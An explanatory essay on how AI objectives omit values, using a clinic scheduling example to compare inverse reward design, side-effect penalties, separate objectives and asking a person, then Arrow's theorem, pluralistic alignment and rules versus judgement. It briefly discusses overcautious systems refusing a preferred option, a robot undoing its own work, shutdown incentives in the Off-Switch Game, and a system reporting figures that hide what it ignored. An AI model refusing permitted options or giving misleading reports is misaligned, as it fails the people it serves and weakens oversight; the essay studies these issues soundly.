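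The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds. The designer's reward covered grass and dirt paths but not lava, because the world she wrote it for had none. In a later world with lava, a robot that followed the reward as written crossed it, while one using inverse reward design largely avoided it. However, this caution can also rule out options the manager would prefer. If 45 patients missed care under D, the manager would prefer D to B by about 0.1, but a system that guards against the highest of the three values would still refuse D. The system also needs some way to represent missed care, or at least to notice that its situation is unfamiliar.

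*Side-effect penalties* need less information about what people value. The system loses points for changing the world, usually in comparison with what would have happened had it done nothing:

$$R' = R - \lambda\, d(s, b)$$

*R* is the stated reward, *s* the state that results, *b* the state without the system's action, *d* a measure of the distance between *s* and *b*, and *λ* the size of the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an early version of this penalty by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), and Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 comparison of several versions.

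If *b* is the starting state, the system may try to stop changes that people are making. If *b* is the world as it would have been without the system, the system may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back because it would have broken if the robot had not acted. They avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a second, randomly generated goal. In puzzles based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die on a grid, this prevented many side effects with a modest loss of performance.

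A penalty could flag schedule D because it moves hundreds of appointments, even if nobody has thought about buses. But the penalty would equally discourage a schedule that reduced missed care from 40 patients per 1,000 to 10, because the 40 who already miss care would count as normal.

*Multi-objective methods* keep objectives separate instead of adding them up. The system can discard any option that is worse than another on some objective and better on none, then let a person choose from the rest. By contrast, Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains separate models to judge helpfulness and harm, then makes a language model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

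Reporting objectives separately shows trade-offs that a total would hide, but it doesn't add an objective that was left out. Schedule D is both faster and cheaper than B, so a system with only those objectives would discard B, the manager's best schedule, before she saw the shortlist. If the system also reports missed care as a third, unweighted figure, B stays on the list. The shortlist grows quickly as objectives are added. Among 1,000 options with unrelated scores, about 7 stay on the shortlist with two objectives, 29 with three and 270 with six.

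The remaining approach is to *ask a person when uncertain*. Suppose the system assigns a 10 per cent chance to 90 patients per 1,000 missing care under D and a 90 per cent chance to 40 missing it. By the manager's values, D is 1.02 worse than B in the first case and 0.23 better in the second. If the system acts without asking, it should choose D, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.23 − 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.105. If it asks first and the manager finds out which case is true, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.207. Asking is therefore worth about 0.10, or $10,200 a month in overtime.

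*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses similar reasoning to show that a system that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let a sensible person switch it off. A system that is certain gains nothing by asking. If the system has never considered the buses, it will not ask about them, and a manager who hasn't considered them either may approve D anyway.

| Approach | What it can catch | What it can miss |
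|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A value that hardly varied in the cases the designer had in mind | A concern that the system cannot represent |
| Side-effect penalties | An unforeseen harm that involves a large change | A harm that already exists |
| Separate objectives | A trade-off hidden in a total | Anything that nobody measures |
| Asking a person | A concern that the system suspects and the person can judge | A concern that neither has thought of |

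An exclusion record would make each of these methods work better. The designer could use it to decide which extra features inverse reward design should represent, which changes to penalise most, which figures to show beside the objectives, and when the system should ask.

### Whether a longer list helps

People who want a longer list point out that a system can sacrifice whatever is not on it. Others object that extra items dilute the weights of the important ones, as they do in decision models. A prose specification has no weights, but a longer one has more places where rules can conflict. Xie and colleagues' 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, while OpenAI's five values make ten. But Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and conflicts that used to be between two specific rules may now be inside a single broad heading.

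An exclusion record avoids some of this dispute because its entries have no weight and don't instruct the system. The list of things to optimise can then stay short while the list of things to watch is longer. A longer watch list means more surveys and false alarms, but it doesn't dilute the weights in the objective.

### Whether one objective can serve several groups

Even a complete list of values leaves open whose priorities it should reflect. Suppose the clinic lets three groups vote on schedules A, B and D. Schedule D would leave 90 patients per 1,000 without care. The finance office ranks the schedules by cost, with D first, then B, then A. Patients with cars want the shortest wait and rank them A, D, B. Patients who come by bus rank them B, A, D. With one vote per group, D beats B, B beats A, and A beats D, each by two votes to one, so no schedule wins. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951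 that this kind of difficulty is general, because no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. The clinic can avoid it by comparing how much each group gains or loses, as the manager does with weights, but then somebody has to decide how many days of waiting for one patient equal a missed appointment for another.

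Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* look for ways to serve people with different values without forcing those values into one ranking. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) suggest that a language model could present a range of reasonable answers, adopt the perspective a user chooses, or reflect the distribution of views in a population. These are sensible ways to answer a question about politics or religion, but they are less help to the clinic, which can run only one schedule.

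LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants affected communities to be able to contest the answer. His framework separates faults in the objective from gaps in people's information and from conflicts between the people the system should serve. The exclusion record helps mostly with the gaps in information. The groups at the clinic can agree that somebody should count missed care even if they disagree about the weight of transport. But if the patients' representative reopens the objective and the finance office outvotes her, the omission will remain even though the clinic has noticed it.

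### Judgement or enumeration

Both companies' current documents favour judgement over detailed rules, at least in cases the instructions don't cover. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply Anthropic's earlier guidelines to new situations. That is partly why Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses the reasons behind the company's intentions.

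In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained models with a single general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it surprisingly well and expressed little interest in goals such as power or self-preservation. Longer, more specific constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. These models are old, and newer ones probably generalise better.

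Relying on a model's judgement has its own risks. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A list of concerns is easier to check, because an outsider can read it to see whether a concern is included, but would have to test the model's behaviour to see whether its judgement accounts for that concern.

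For the clinic, judgement is probably the better way to find concerns that nobody listed. A capable model might well reject schedule D unprompted, or at least ask about the buses. The manager would still need the monthly survey, because a system could report a wait of 12 days whether or not it had taken the buses into account.
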